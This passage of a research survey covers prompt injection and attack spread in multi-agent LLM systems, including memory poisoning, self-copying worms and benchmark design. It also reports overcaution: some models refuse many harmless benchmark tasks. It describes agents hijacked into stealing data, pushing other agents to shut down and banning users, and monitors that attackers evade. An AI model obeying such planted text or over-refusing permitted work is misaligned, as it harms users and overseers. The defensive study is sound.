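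Trail of Bits' pajaMAS demonstrations show how an attacker can spread a hijacking over several steps. They are working examples that use Google's Agent Development Kit, with no measured success rates.

In one attack, a web page contains a false user preference for the browsing agent to save in its memory, which is to pass any code it finds to the code-execution agent. Nothing harmful happens until the user asks about a second page that has code on it. In a more elaborate version, the browsing agent also opens a page of medical records before the second page. The code on the second page is deliberately incomplete, so the browsing agent fills the gaps with the medical data, and the code-execution agent sends the data to the attacker.

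In another demonstration, the attacker's first web page gets the system to build and host a second page, which plants the false preference. This works because the code-execution agent can create web pages and the browsing agent can visit them. The demonstrations also include a tool whose name suggests that it makes web results safe, but which inserts the attacker's instructions into them.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar weakness in a live agent named Ash. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the online document and later added "holidays" with special rules, which Ash followed by trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members. Comparing Ash's memory with a trusted copy would not have revealed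 these changes, because the saved link stayed the same.

### Deployed products

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described a hijacking of Now Assist, the AI platform of the business software company ServiceNow. Its agents can find one another and ask for help, and the default settings group them into teams. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, an attacker plants text that a low-privilege agent will read, and that agent recruits a more powerful one. The attacker can then copy confidential data, change records or gain further privileges.

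The attack worked even with the platform's protection features switched on. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research on the security of such software, told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but is expected under certain default settings. His account describes a research finding rather than an actual theft.

Coding tools that delegate work are exposed to a less conspicuous attack. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested unmodified copies of Claude Code and Codex on 180 questions about fictional events. The answers were in a collection of files, but the researchers had added forged records to it. One forgery was a note in which a senior archivist claimed that the genuine record had been misread. Another combined this note with a correction notice and several later sources that repeated the false claim. Each forgery had two visible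 flaws: it was dated earlier than the record it contradicted, and it had no catalogue entry.

The table shows how many of the 180 questions each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery. The orchestrators were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the weaker models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Orchestrator delegates to the weaker model | Orchestrator delegates to an equally strong model |
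|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined forgery | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation was harmless when both models were strong. Haiku often left warning signs out of its reports to Opus, but how much of the harm this caused is unclear. With the combined forgery, Haiku's reports mentioned the suspicious origin of the records in 96 of 180 cases. Opus accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96 cases (22%) and in 54 of the other 84 (64%). With the archivist's note, Opus accepted the claim in 4 of the 55 cases where the report mentioned the suspicious origin (7%) and in 16 of the other 125 (13%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

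The paper's title overstates the findings, though. Opus made the system considerably safer against the combined forgery than Haiku was alone. Some forgeries also worked on the orchestrator without any delegation. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a plain correction notice in 172 of 180 cases.

These forgeries contain no instructions, so they follow the false-precondition path and are not strictly hijackings. Wang and Mannby also planted explicit instructions addressed to automated readers, but these failed everywhere they tried them.

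### Results on newer models

Open commands now fail against many newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested planted instructions on systems with an orchestrator and several specialised agents, using 949 cases per model and no added defence. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Triedman and colleagues tested models older than any of these, so the attack success rates they reported are a poor guide to current systems.

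A model can have a low attack success rate for reasons other than good judgement. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks with no attack present, and an agent can't be hijacked during a task it refuses to start. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an attack success rate of 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may often have failed at the attacker's task too. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. In large trials, attackers who adapted to their target have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

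Attackers who adapt tend to replace direct commands with text that looks like routine documents. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test platform for individual agents, an automated attacker running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 practised against GPT-5.1. Without human guidance, it settled on text that resembled software documentation, compliance policies and internal memos. In Shapira and colleagues' study, one agent rejected more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags and similar tricks, but an attacker took control of Ash with an ordinary-looking set of community rules.

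### Valid handoffs, wrong payment

Suppose the payer takes account numbers only from a protected supplier record, which should keep it safe from a doctored invoice. The company then adds an orchestrator and a records agent, the only agent allowed to edit that record. The attacker's invoice lists account 82 and includes a fake payment-system error saying that the supplier's bank details have expired and need updating before payment.

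| Handoff | Message | Why it looks valid |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk to orchestrator | Pay this invoice | The clerk may order payments |
| Orchestrator to reader | Extract the details | This is a necessary step |
| Reader to orchestrator | 4,200 euros, account 82, bank details expired | The report matches the invoice |
| Orchestrator to records agent | Update the account to 82 | The orchestrator may request updates |
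| Records agent to orchestrator | Record updated | The statement is true |
| Orchestrator to checker | Compare the invoice with the purchase order | The goods and price match |
| Orchestrator to payer | Pay 4,200 euros to the account on record | The payer uses the protected record |

Every message arrives as its sender wrote it, and every agent does its normal job. The records agent is the confused deputy because it uses its authority over the supplier record on behalf of a stranger.

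Yang and colleagues explain such failures as losing track of the origin, purpose or scope of authority as it passes along a chain. All three are lost here. The new account number came from the invoice, but the records agent receives only a request from the orchestrator. The clerk asked for a payment, not a change to the supplier's bank details. The clerk also approved a single payment of 4,200 euros, but the altered record will also send every later payment for this supplier to the attacker.

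A supplier that really had changed banks could produce the same sequence of messages. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to contact the supplier using details that did not come from the invoice.

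## How an attack spreads and which positions matter most

In the last example, the attacker's text reached only the reader and the orchestrator, but the damage came from the records agent and the payer. How far an attack gets depends partly on what the first affected agent passes on:

- A wrong result, such as "the supplier's account ends in 82", travels only as far as the agents that use it.
- An instruction, such as "skip the purchase-order check", normally stops with the agent that carries it out.
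- A self-copying instruction also tells each receiver to repeat it to others, so it can reach agents that have no link to the first one.

The scenario that began the attack matters less at this stage, since all three can give the checker the same message.

### Wrong results

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked one false claim through six agent frameworks. They wrote an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five frameworks, every agent did. A reviewer or quality-assurance agent did not reliably stop the spread.

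Their model follows s_i(t), the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − ∏_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

The product covers every agent j that sends messages to agent i. β is the chance that one affected sender convinces a receiver in a round, and δ is the rate at which affected agents drop the claim. For complete graphs, the best fit for β was 0.37, so three affected senders together have a 75% chance of convincing a receiver in a round (1 − 0.63³). The fitted δ was at most 0.025 in every topology, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves.

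According to the model, a rare claim starts to spread if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of links. In a complete graph of five agents, ρ(A) is 4, which easily meets the condition. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0, so the rule predicts no growth, but a claim can still pass down the chain to the last agent. Xie and colleagues call their risk measure a heuristic.

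The starting point made a large difference in star topologies, where a central agent exchanges messages with workers that have no links to one another. A claim that started at the centre reached every agent in both frameworks tested. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

These cascades began in an agent's standing instructions, so they are evidence about agent manipulation. When Xie and colleagues instead put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final output. Presenting the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix raised the success rate to 77–100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it was 32–52%.

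### Instructions that copy themselves

Researchers were already studying self-copying attacks in 2024. *Agent Smith* (2024) described how a single doctored image could jailbreak a million agents that retrieve images. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied self-copying text and compared it with an instruction that did not copy itself. When agents saw only part of the message history, the ordinary instruction rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying one could continue down the chain.

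When all agents shared the full history, however, the ordinary instruction worked better than the self-copying one for stealing data in larger groups, because each agent had to do its part of the theft but didn't also have to reproduce the attack. Self-copying attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to garble them or carry them out badly.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one affected agent, the attack took over all ten agents in about five turns and all fifty in about eleven. It died out unless it also manipulated the scores that determine which memories an agent recalls.

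Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) used a self-copying attack in *CORBA* to stop agents from working. A blocked agent keeps producing the same useless response, which it feeds back to itself and sends to its neighbours. In the invoice system, the supplier would not be paid, and the company would still be charged for the useless model calls.

In tests on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack blocked 57–98% of agents across five topologies, compared with 32–82% for an earlier attack. In theory it blocks every agent it can reach, but in tests it blocked a smaller share of agents in larger groups. In AutoGen with GPT-4o-mini, it blocked all the agents in groups of three and 79% in groups of ten. The earlier attack sometimes blocked more agents, as with five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in AutoGen, where it blocked 74% and the later attack blocked 22%.

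### A laboratory of seven agents

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tracked how malicious instructions spread through a simulated chemistry laboratory. An agent called Atlas managed six specialist agents, which handled literature, modelling, equipment design, synthesis advice, data analysis and the laboratory robot. All seven could message one another and run code. Their task was to improve the crystals of a porous material.

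Once the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion. They never sent it to Atlas, which had authority over the others, or to Deng, the robot's operator, which would probably have obeyed without spreading it. The attack therefore usually had to pass through several agents. The agents mostly reworded the instruction as they passed it on, so a filter that looked for the original text could miss later versions.

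Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of protection, each in a passive and an active form. Safety instructions told agents to watch for suspicious messages and, in the active form, to warn other agents. "Vaccines" gave agents false memories of safely handling a malicious request, such as an order to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address. In the passive form the agent remembered refusing, and in the active form it also remembered alerting others. None of these protections mentioned explosions.

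Each combination of model and protection had 36 runs. A separate test measured cooperation by giving agents unusual but harmless instructions. The table shows averages across five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o), then the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Protection | No explosion, all models | Harmless instructions followed, all models | No explosion, GPT-4o | Harmless instructions followed, GPT-4o |
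|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Passive false memory | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Active false memory | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

The "tax" in the title is the loss of cooperation, and almost all of it came from the safety instructions. The false memories gave similar protection with almost no loss of cooperation, although the difference between the active memory and the active instruction was only four runs in 180. Results also varied by model. Safety instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, reducing its explosion-free runs from 86.1% to 72.2% with the passive version and 66.7% with the active one. GPT-4o-mini avoided an explosion in only half its runs, with or without the passive memory.

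The cooperation test may overstate the loss of cooperation. Following a strange request is only a rough measure of teamwork, and an agent that questions such requests could still do its normal work well. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring what the whole system achieves instead.

### Persistence in files, memory and new agents

Clearing an agent's conversation also removes the attacker's text, unless the agent has saved a copy that it will read again. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes how this happens in three steps. An agent writes the attacker's text to a lasting store, the system later loads that store into a model's input, and the model then takes a risky action, such as changing a setting or messaging another agent. The agent has permission for each step, so controls that check one action at a time may miss the attack.

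Zha and Wang assume an attacker who can post in a channel that agents read or plant text in documents and web pages, but cannot open the agents' files, change their software or exploit conventional bugs. From a single message, the attack spread through three agents in each of three open-source frameworks, and from one framework to another, with no further human action. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in all tests. The spread results are mostly reported as a tick for each framework, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

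Removing the agent's permission to send messages stopped the attack from spreading but left it in the agent's files. Without permission to write files, the agent could still spread the attack, but the attack did not persist. Removing both permissions stopped the attack completely but also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

Where an agent saves the attacker's text also affects how often the attack spreads. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) arranged brief meetings between pairs of agents. After each meeting, the agents lost the conversation and kept only their files. If an agent had saved the text in a file that the software automatically adds to its system prompt, the attack passed to the next agent in 55% of meetings. The rate was lower for text in other files (17%), mainly because the agent never brought it up again.

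*AgentWorm* (2026) reports a similar cycle in a widely used framework across five models. The attack changes an agent's core configuration, survives restarts and spreads to each new agent the infected agent contacts. None of the public configurations the researchers examined had enabled the controls that could break the cycle.

Shared storage can also keep an attack going after a company replaces the affected agents. In the invoice system, the altered supplier record would remain even if the company replaced the reader and the orchestrator. An agent that creates other agents could also pass the attack on through the profiles it writes for them. Those compromised agents would keep running after the company restarted the agent that created them. This route is plausible but less well tested than files and memory.

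### Limits on spread

If each meeting passes on an attack with probability p, the attack tends to grow when an affected agent meets more than 1/p others. If p is 55%, two meetings are enough. However, the content can change as it spreads. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, a message promoting American dominance gradually became one about the agents' dependence on their Linux software. It kept spreading but no longer carried the attacker's goal. Attacks that included instructions to copy the message exactly kept their content better.

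Spread also depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even a Sonnet agent that started with the attack in its instructions removed it and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer or stronger models are not always safer. Harmful content generally spread less well than harmless content. In one case with harmless content, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents abandoned its coding task to work on software for translating whale sounds.

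A short warning about self-spreading ideas protected agents almost completely, and some warned agents persuaded affected ones to remove the attack. The same methods failed to produce an attack that spread by text alone on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. The researchers also found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

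Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk of an attack spreading between agents is real but currently limited, partly because an attacker who captures one agent often gains control of the machine all the agents share. They warn that the risk could grow as companies use more specialised agents, because spreading might be the only way to reach an agent with a particular permission.

### Predicting which channels matter

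*MESA* directly measures how much each position matters. It replaces the messages on one channel with plausible but false information while the other agents carry on as normal. The task, model and topology stay fixed, so differences in damage reflect the channel. In a customer-service test, agents decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs, each seeing only the records its role required. The most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks.

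MESA tries to predict these channels without running any attacks. It combines eight measurements. Six describe the channel's place in the graph, such as how many shortest paths run through it, whether messages have another route, and how well connected the agents at either end are. The other two come from harmless test runs, which measure how much accuracy falls when the channel is removed or its messages are replaced with empty filler. Each measurement becomes a rank r_f(e) from 0 to 1, reversed where necessary so that higher means riskier, and the score for channel e is the average:

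MESA(e) = (1/8) Σ_f r_f(e)

In customer service, the top 10% of channels by this score accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for random selection and 39.6% for the best possible ranking, which used actual attack results. The six graph measurements alone captured only 16.9%, so most of the predictive power came from the test runs. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B.

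The selection was coarser than the percentages suggest. The systems had between 4 and 14 channels and the method rounds up, so "the top 10%" meant a single channel in four of the five topologies. The ranking also helped little when agents shared the same information. In software engineering, where every agent saw the full specification, it beat random selection by only 1.2 percentage points.

A detector that compared messages with other evidence prevented 32.2% of attacks when it protected the top-ranked 20% of channels, against 14.0% when it protected randomly chosen channels. Protecting every channel prevented only 34.0% and lowered accuracy on normal tasks from 93.3% to 90.9%. Protecting the top-ranked channels was therefore nearly as effective as protecting all of them and required far less checking, but the detector still missed about two-thirds of attacks. The estimates are imprecise,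 with 95% confidence intervals of 21–44% for the ranked channels and 0–29% for the random ones.

A fixed set of protected channels is also easy to avoid. In tests where the defender protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time if the attacker knew only the ranking and 58.3% if the attacker also knew which channels were protected. Choosing the two protected channels at random from the top four reduced the 58.3% rate to 47.8% but raised the 9.2% rate to 12.8%.

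The most damaging channels are often hard for attackers to reach. When agents were arranged in a ring, attacks on internal channels succeeded about 70% of the time, but required the attacker to intercept messages or take over an internal agent. Attacks on channels that outsiders could influence more easily, through customer messages or database records, succeeded 5–18% of the time. Database reports were more dangerous than customer messages because other agents treated them as fact.

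### Why studies disagree about topology

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early comparison of how topology affects security, found that stars were more vulnerable to attack than other topologies. *MESA* instead found that chains and rings generally fared worst. In its customer-service test, the average attack success rate was about 35% in a chain and 10% in a complete graph.

Part of the explanation is that the studies examine different kinds of spread. A self-copying instruction spreads more easily over short routes, and in a star no agent is more than two steps from any other. This fits Zhou and colleagues' results, in which the star had the most blocked agents for three of the four models. When a wrong result spreads, extra links can help agents resist it by bringing in other evidence, but only if some agent has that evidence. In Xie and colleagues' complete graphs, the false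 notice reached almost every agent within three steps, probably because none of them had grounds to reject it.

The model and the attacker's entry point matter as well. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested harmful requests and found that the riskiest topology was the star for Qwen3-VL and the complete graph for Llama 70B. GPT-5.4's harmful-task rate never exceeded 3%. Topologies also ranked differently in the two sets of Agent-in-the-Middle results. A topology's name is therefore a poor guide to its safety unless you also know what each agent can check.

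### Early and late corruption in the invoice system

Suppose an attacker can corrupt either the reader-to-checker link or the checker-to-payer link. The attacker changes the amount from 4,200 to 9,200 euros, or the account from 17 to 82. The following probabilities are invented.

The checker notices a wrong amount 90% of the time, because the purchase order gives the price, but notices a wrong account only 5% of the time. The payer independently notices either change 10% of the time. The table shows the chance that the wrong payment goes through.

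| Change | Corrupted before the checker | Corrupted just before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% | 90% |
| Account | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% | 90% |

Attacking later makes the wrong amount ten times as likely to go through, because the attack avoids the checker. It makes little difference to whether the wrong account goes through, because the checker would probably have missed that anyway.

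Suppose the company can afford one monitor, which has its own copy of the purchase order and stops 80% of wrong amounts. On the first link, the monitor cuts the early attack's success rate from 9% to 1.8% but leaves the late attack's at 90%. On the second link, it cuts the early attack's rate to 1.8% and the late attack's to 18%, because both wrong amounts have to pass through that link. The second link is therefore the better place to protect this payment. However, if the reader also sent the invoice details to a bookkeeping agent, the reader's error could enter the company's accounts without passing through the monitor.

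## How test scenarios are constructed

The probabilities in the last example were invented. To measure real ones, researchers build a scenario in which they know exactly what the attacker changed and can rerun the same job without the attack. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of 35 security tasks for agents, bases each scenario on a policy that states what needs protection, which actions are allowed and what counts as a violation. The tools, data, planted documents and automatic checks follow from that policy.

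Each decision in constructing a test scenario rules out some conclusions. ACIArena, a benchmark by An and colleagues, is a good example because it covers all three scenarios. Each of its 1,356 test cases pairs an ordinary task with one of 28 attacks. The attacks use three surfaces (inputs, agent profiles and messages) and have three objectives (hijacking, disruption and exfiltration).

### A system and a task that needs cooperation

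Researchers can build their own test systems, as Kavathekar and colleagues did, or use existing ones. A purpose-built system is easier to control but may not resemble any system in use. An and colleagues gave six existing systems a common interface so the same attack code could run on all of them. They limited most conversations to three turns, so their tests cannot show what an attacker could do by adding small distortions over many rounds.

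The task must require more than one agent. If one honest agent can finish it alone, the system may succeed despite a compromised member, and the damage won't show up in the results. An and colleagues collected problems in mathematics, programming, science and medicine from six standard test sets. An LLM then scored each problem from 1 to 5 for complexity, ambiguity and decomposability (how naturally it splits into sub-goals). They kept problems that were complex, easy to divide and unambiguous.

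The scenarios also exclude open-ended work such as creative writing, because a poor result there could have causes other than the attack. This makes failures easier to attribute, but the results provide little evidence about drafting or negotiating. The scores are also only a model's ratings. A single agent may still be able to solve a problem that divides neatly into parts.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a configurable framework for testing multi-agent systems, forces cooperation by limiting what each agent can do. In one version of its desktop tests, one agent can only use the mouse, another can only type text, a third can only press key combinations and a fourth can only scroll. Most jobs therefore need more than one agent, though few companies would choose to divide work this way.

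Splitting an existing single-agent benchmark among several agents saves work but can make its tasks harder. Peters-Gill and colleagues built their test set, MultiAgentDojo, by dividing the tools of AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. They first checked that the split had not made the harmless tasks much harder. Otherwise, a failure during an attack might have been caused by the split rather than the attack.

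A test also needs a single-agent comparison to show whether having several agents caused the problem. Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that studied an attack that could also be run on one agent, only six included such a run. Hagag and colleagues made this comparison in browser tests, where Qwen3-235B carried out 17% of harmful requests when it worked alone and 36% when an orchestrator divided the work among several agents. The user made those requests, so this is closer to jailbreaking than to any of the three scenarios, but the same comparison would work for a planted instruction.

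### The attacker's position and access

ACIArena's attacker compromises one agent at a time. An and colleagues based this limit on Byzantine fault tolerance, since allowing a larger share of hostile agents would be a stronger assumption and could break any guarantee. The attacker cannot inspect the system's internal workflow or the model's gradients. The attack code edits an agent's profile, inputs or messages directly, though, so the test begins after the attacker has gained access.

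Collusion also requires more than one attacker. Hagag and colleagues tested it with two coding agents working in the same software project. Each agent made a change that was harmless by itself, but the combined changes created a security flaw. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 30% of runs, compared with 72% when one compromised GPT-5.4 agent inserted a flaw alone.

ORBIT defines the attacker's position through separate settings for what the attacker knows, how many attempts or agents it has, whether the attack text persists, and which parts of the system it can reach. A researcher can therefore change only the attacker's knowledge and keep the attack text the same. The comparison of MAST with Agent-in-the-Middle did not separate the attacker's knowledge from the attack text.

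*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much less power. The attacker is a legitimate participant with valid credentials and can change only what its role normally allows it to publish or return. For example, it might exaggerate its abilities in its public description, or claim an approval that it has no authority to give. It cannot steal credentials, tamper with links or work with an accomplice. This is a fair model of a dishonest supplier, but it excludes message corruption by definition.

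Most tests also start with the attacker already in the system. In 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, membership was fixed before the run, so the tests could not measure how a system decides which agents to admit. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. It tests systems that use the Agent2Agent protocol, in which agents advertise themselves through a public description called an AgentCard. Two of its six attacks exploit that description.

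### A goal that a program can check

An attacker's aim, such as stealing money, has to become an event that a program can recognise. Li and colleagues define a separate event for each attack:

| Attack | What the attacker does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCard spoofing | Registers near-copies of a genuine agent's card | The system fails to pick the genuine card out of 11 |
| Capability cloaking | Advertises harmless functions but has hidden ones | The system does significantly worse on ordinary tasks |
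| Cycle overflow | Gets agents to pass subtasks round in a loop | The run times out without a final result |
| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks and never supplies the input they need | The number of waiting tasks reaches a set limit |
| Agent-side request forgery | Supplies a file link that points to an internal resource | The agent opens the link and returns a planted test string |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a document with hidden code | The code runs when the user's browser displays the document |

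Some of these events are better evidence than others. When a planted string comes back, it is hard to explain except as a successful attack. In the spoofing test, a system that picked cards at random would be fooled ten times out of eleven, so a system with a 90% attack success rate would be doing no worse than chance. The cloaking test detects a hidden function only if it makes the system worse at its job, so an agent that worked well while copying the user's data would go undetected.

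Li and colleagues ran the six attacks, none of which alters a message in transit, on the protocol's official demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance. Several attacks succeeded every time. Because these systems exist to show how the protocol works, the results are better evidence about its default safeguards than about a system that a bank has hardened.

An and colleagues check 771 of their 1,356 cases by searching the system's final response for a fixed string. One hijacking attack tries to get the system to write code that contacts a certain web address, and the check searches for that address. One exfiltration attack succeeds if a test key, similar to a password, appears in the response. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can produce both false positives and false negatives. For example, a response that quoted the address as a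 warning would count as a successful attack, while a case where one agent revealed the key to another would count as safe if the final response left the key out.

Disruption can't be detected by searching for a single string, so GPT-4o judges the other 585 cases. Three people checked its judgements on 50 tasks, and it agreed with their majority verdict 98% of the time. However, those tasks were ones An and colleagues had rejected for the benchmark, so GPT-4o may be less accurate on the harder tasks they kept.

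### Writing the attack

The simplest attack is a fixed text that every system receives. This makes comparisons easy, but a system can pass by resisting that wording alone. An and colleagues refined their attacks automatically. Starting from a written goal, a program generated variations of an attack, ran them on several systems and had an LLM score each one. The score was the sum of two ratings, one for how closely the text resembled normal content in the same place, such as a genuine agent profile, and one for the average harm it did across the systems. The best variation became the starting point for the next round.

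Averaging across systems favours attacks that work reasonably well on all of them. An attacker targeting only MetaGPT could tailor the text to its roles, so a low success rate in ACIArena does not rule out a more effective attack on a particular system.

The refinement also stops before the test begins, whereas a real attacker can watch an attempt fail and try something else. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the difference in 945 contests between three attacking and three defending LLMs, in which the attacker read each response before its next attempt. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first attempt counted, and 7.9–16.8% of the time with 15 attempts. The defender started afresh on each attempt, so it could not become suspicious of repeated attempts, as a real system might.

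Hagag and colleagues use fixed attack texts and acknowledge that this probably makes unchanging defences look better than they are.

### Scripting a compromised agent

A researcher can also use a script instead of a model as the attacker. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, a script stands in for an agent that is already fully compromised. It supplies every tool call and every explanation to the person who must approve the action. The suite has 28 variants, including false descriptions, arguments swapped after approval, floods of requests, and reconstructions of six cases from Shapira and colleagues' live trials.

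Scripting the attacker makes large, closely matched comparisons possible. The study ran 27,108 trials of nine ways of asking for approval, using the same software and random seeds for each. A model playing the attacker might refuse, make a mistake, change its wording or give up partway through, as Huang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agents tended to do. A script makes the same attempt every time, so differences in the results come from the approval designs and the simulated approvers.

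But a script can return only what its author put into it. Two of the nine designs let every attack through by construction. The approvers were simulated too, and the researchers assumed that one kind would miss a small change to an email address 20% of the time. Several designs then let through 20% of the attacks that redirected an email to a new recipient. That figure reflects the assumption and does not measure how often people miss such changes.

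The script also never took control of the computer's display, so a confirmation on a separate phone had little chance to outperform one on the same computer, as the paper notes. Scripted attacks are well suited to testing whether a control would stop a particular action, but they cannot show how often a real agent would get as far as attempting it or whether another agent would notice first.

### Clean runs, attacked runs and the outcome

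A clean run shows whether the system can do the task and whether the attacker's goal ever comes about by accident. The clean and attacked runs should be the same except for the attack. Liu and colleagues built 975 matched pairs in which the user's goal, model, topology, tools and starting data stay fixed, and only one attacker-controlled property differs. MESA similarly limited what changed by replacing the messages on one channel at a time.

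The runs also need repeating because a model can give different answers to the same input. An and colleagues ran everything three times with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. They report MetaGPT's hijacking rate in coding as 100%, plus or minus zero. That interval measures only how much the total changed when they reran the same cases, not how it would change with other coding problems or differently worded attacks.

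Cost limits both repetition and the choice of models. Running 50 of Hagag and colleagues' shared coding tasks once, with GPT-5.4 agents and a monitor, cost about $41. An and colleagues say query costs kept them from testing more advanced models such as GPT-5. Missing details may also keep other researchers from repeating a test, since only 18 of the 44 evaluations in Yang and colleagues' audit state exactly how many agents took part.

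The last step is to determine what happened, preferably from a record the agents cannot write to. *Approve What, Exactly?* uses a mock ledger of completed actions, while ACIArena relies on the final response. A final response can show that a system delivered code containing the attacker's function, but not that anyone ran it.

The measured success rate also depends on which step of the attack the researcher checks. In Liu and colleagues' example, a misleading description causes a coordinator to ask the wrong service whether a batch of payments has approval. That first step succeeds whether the next agent accepts the answer and prepares the payments or asks for evidence and holds them. Across three models, first steps often succeeded at least 90% of the time, but the share that went on to cause harm ranged from 7.1% to 100%.

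Flaws in the test material can be mistaken for findings. In one part of *Approve What, Exactly?*, 15 language models acted as approvers and refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the full details. In most of these refusals, the models rejected placeholder text that the test used instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%.

### ACIArena's results without defences

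The table shows An and colleagues' coding results with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and no added defence.

| System | Agents | Tasks solved without attack | Hijacking success | Disruption success | Exfiltration success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 5 | 51.11% | 100% | 88.89% | 80.22% |
| LLM Debate | 4 | 54.44% | 100% | 86.67% | 80.22% |
| Self Consistency | 6 | 52.78% | 95.00% | 76.89% | 80.00% |
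| AutoGen | 2 | 51.11% | 80.83% | 90.89% | 77.55% |
| AgentVerse | 4 | 57.78% | 48.05% | 45.78% | 80.45% |
| CAMEL | 4 | 14.44% | 20.28% | 59.11% | 26.00% |

CAMEL had by far the lowest hijacking success rate, at 20.28%, but it solved only 14.44% of the tasks without an attack. An and colleagues suggest that it may fail to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reason that it fails to carry out the user's. Its medical results support this. It solved 7.33% of problems drawn from a four-option multiple-choice set, where guessing would get about 25%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. AgentVerse is a better example of resistance to hijacking, because it solved the most tasks and still had a fairly low hijacking success rate, though it did no better than the others against exfiltration.

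An and colleagues conclude that topology alone predicts robustness poorly. Their most direct evidence is a separate experiment with CORBA, the self-copying attack that blocks agents. They kept each topology fixed and changed the agents' profiles to fact-checkers, mathematicians or software architects. An attack that almost always worked with one set of profiles could largely fail with another, and the ranking of topologies changed between sets.

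LLM Debate and AgentVerse each have four agents in what An and colleagues class as a hierarchical pattern, and they solved similar numbers of coding tasks. Hijacking succeeded in every case against LLM Debate and in about half against AgentVerse. One difference is that AgentVerse has agents that criticise and evaluate the work. An and colleagues think such roles help, especially when the critic's exchanges with other agents are limited. The six systems in the table differ in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the critic. In hijacking tests on mathematics problems, however, the critic was the most harmful agent to compromise in both CAMEL and AgentVerse.

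The type of work also made a large difference. Hijacking LLM Debate succeeded in 100% of coding cases but only 16.88% of mathematics cases, with the same agents and links. An and colleagues attribute this to code being long and complex enough to hide an addition, and to the fact that an instruction can change it directly. However, some attacks were written specifically for programming, so the attacks varied as well as the subject.

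Averaged across systems, attacks through inputs usually had the highest success rates for hijacking and exfiltration, with malicious agents slightly behind. Malicious agents often did better at disruption. Message poisoning varied most, succeeding almost every time at some disruption goals but failing at exfiltration. These averages do not show which attack surface is most dangerous, because the attack texts differed between surfaces.

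### Three matched tests of the invoice system

A fairer comparison would give all three attackers the same goal. In the original invoice system, the payer takes the account number from the checker, and the genuine account ends in 17. The attacker succeeds if a mock bank's ledger shows 4,200 euros going to account 82. The model, tools, topology, purchase order and clerk's request are the same in every run.

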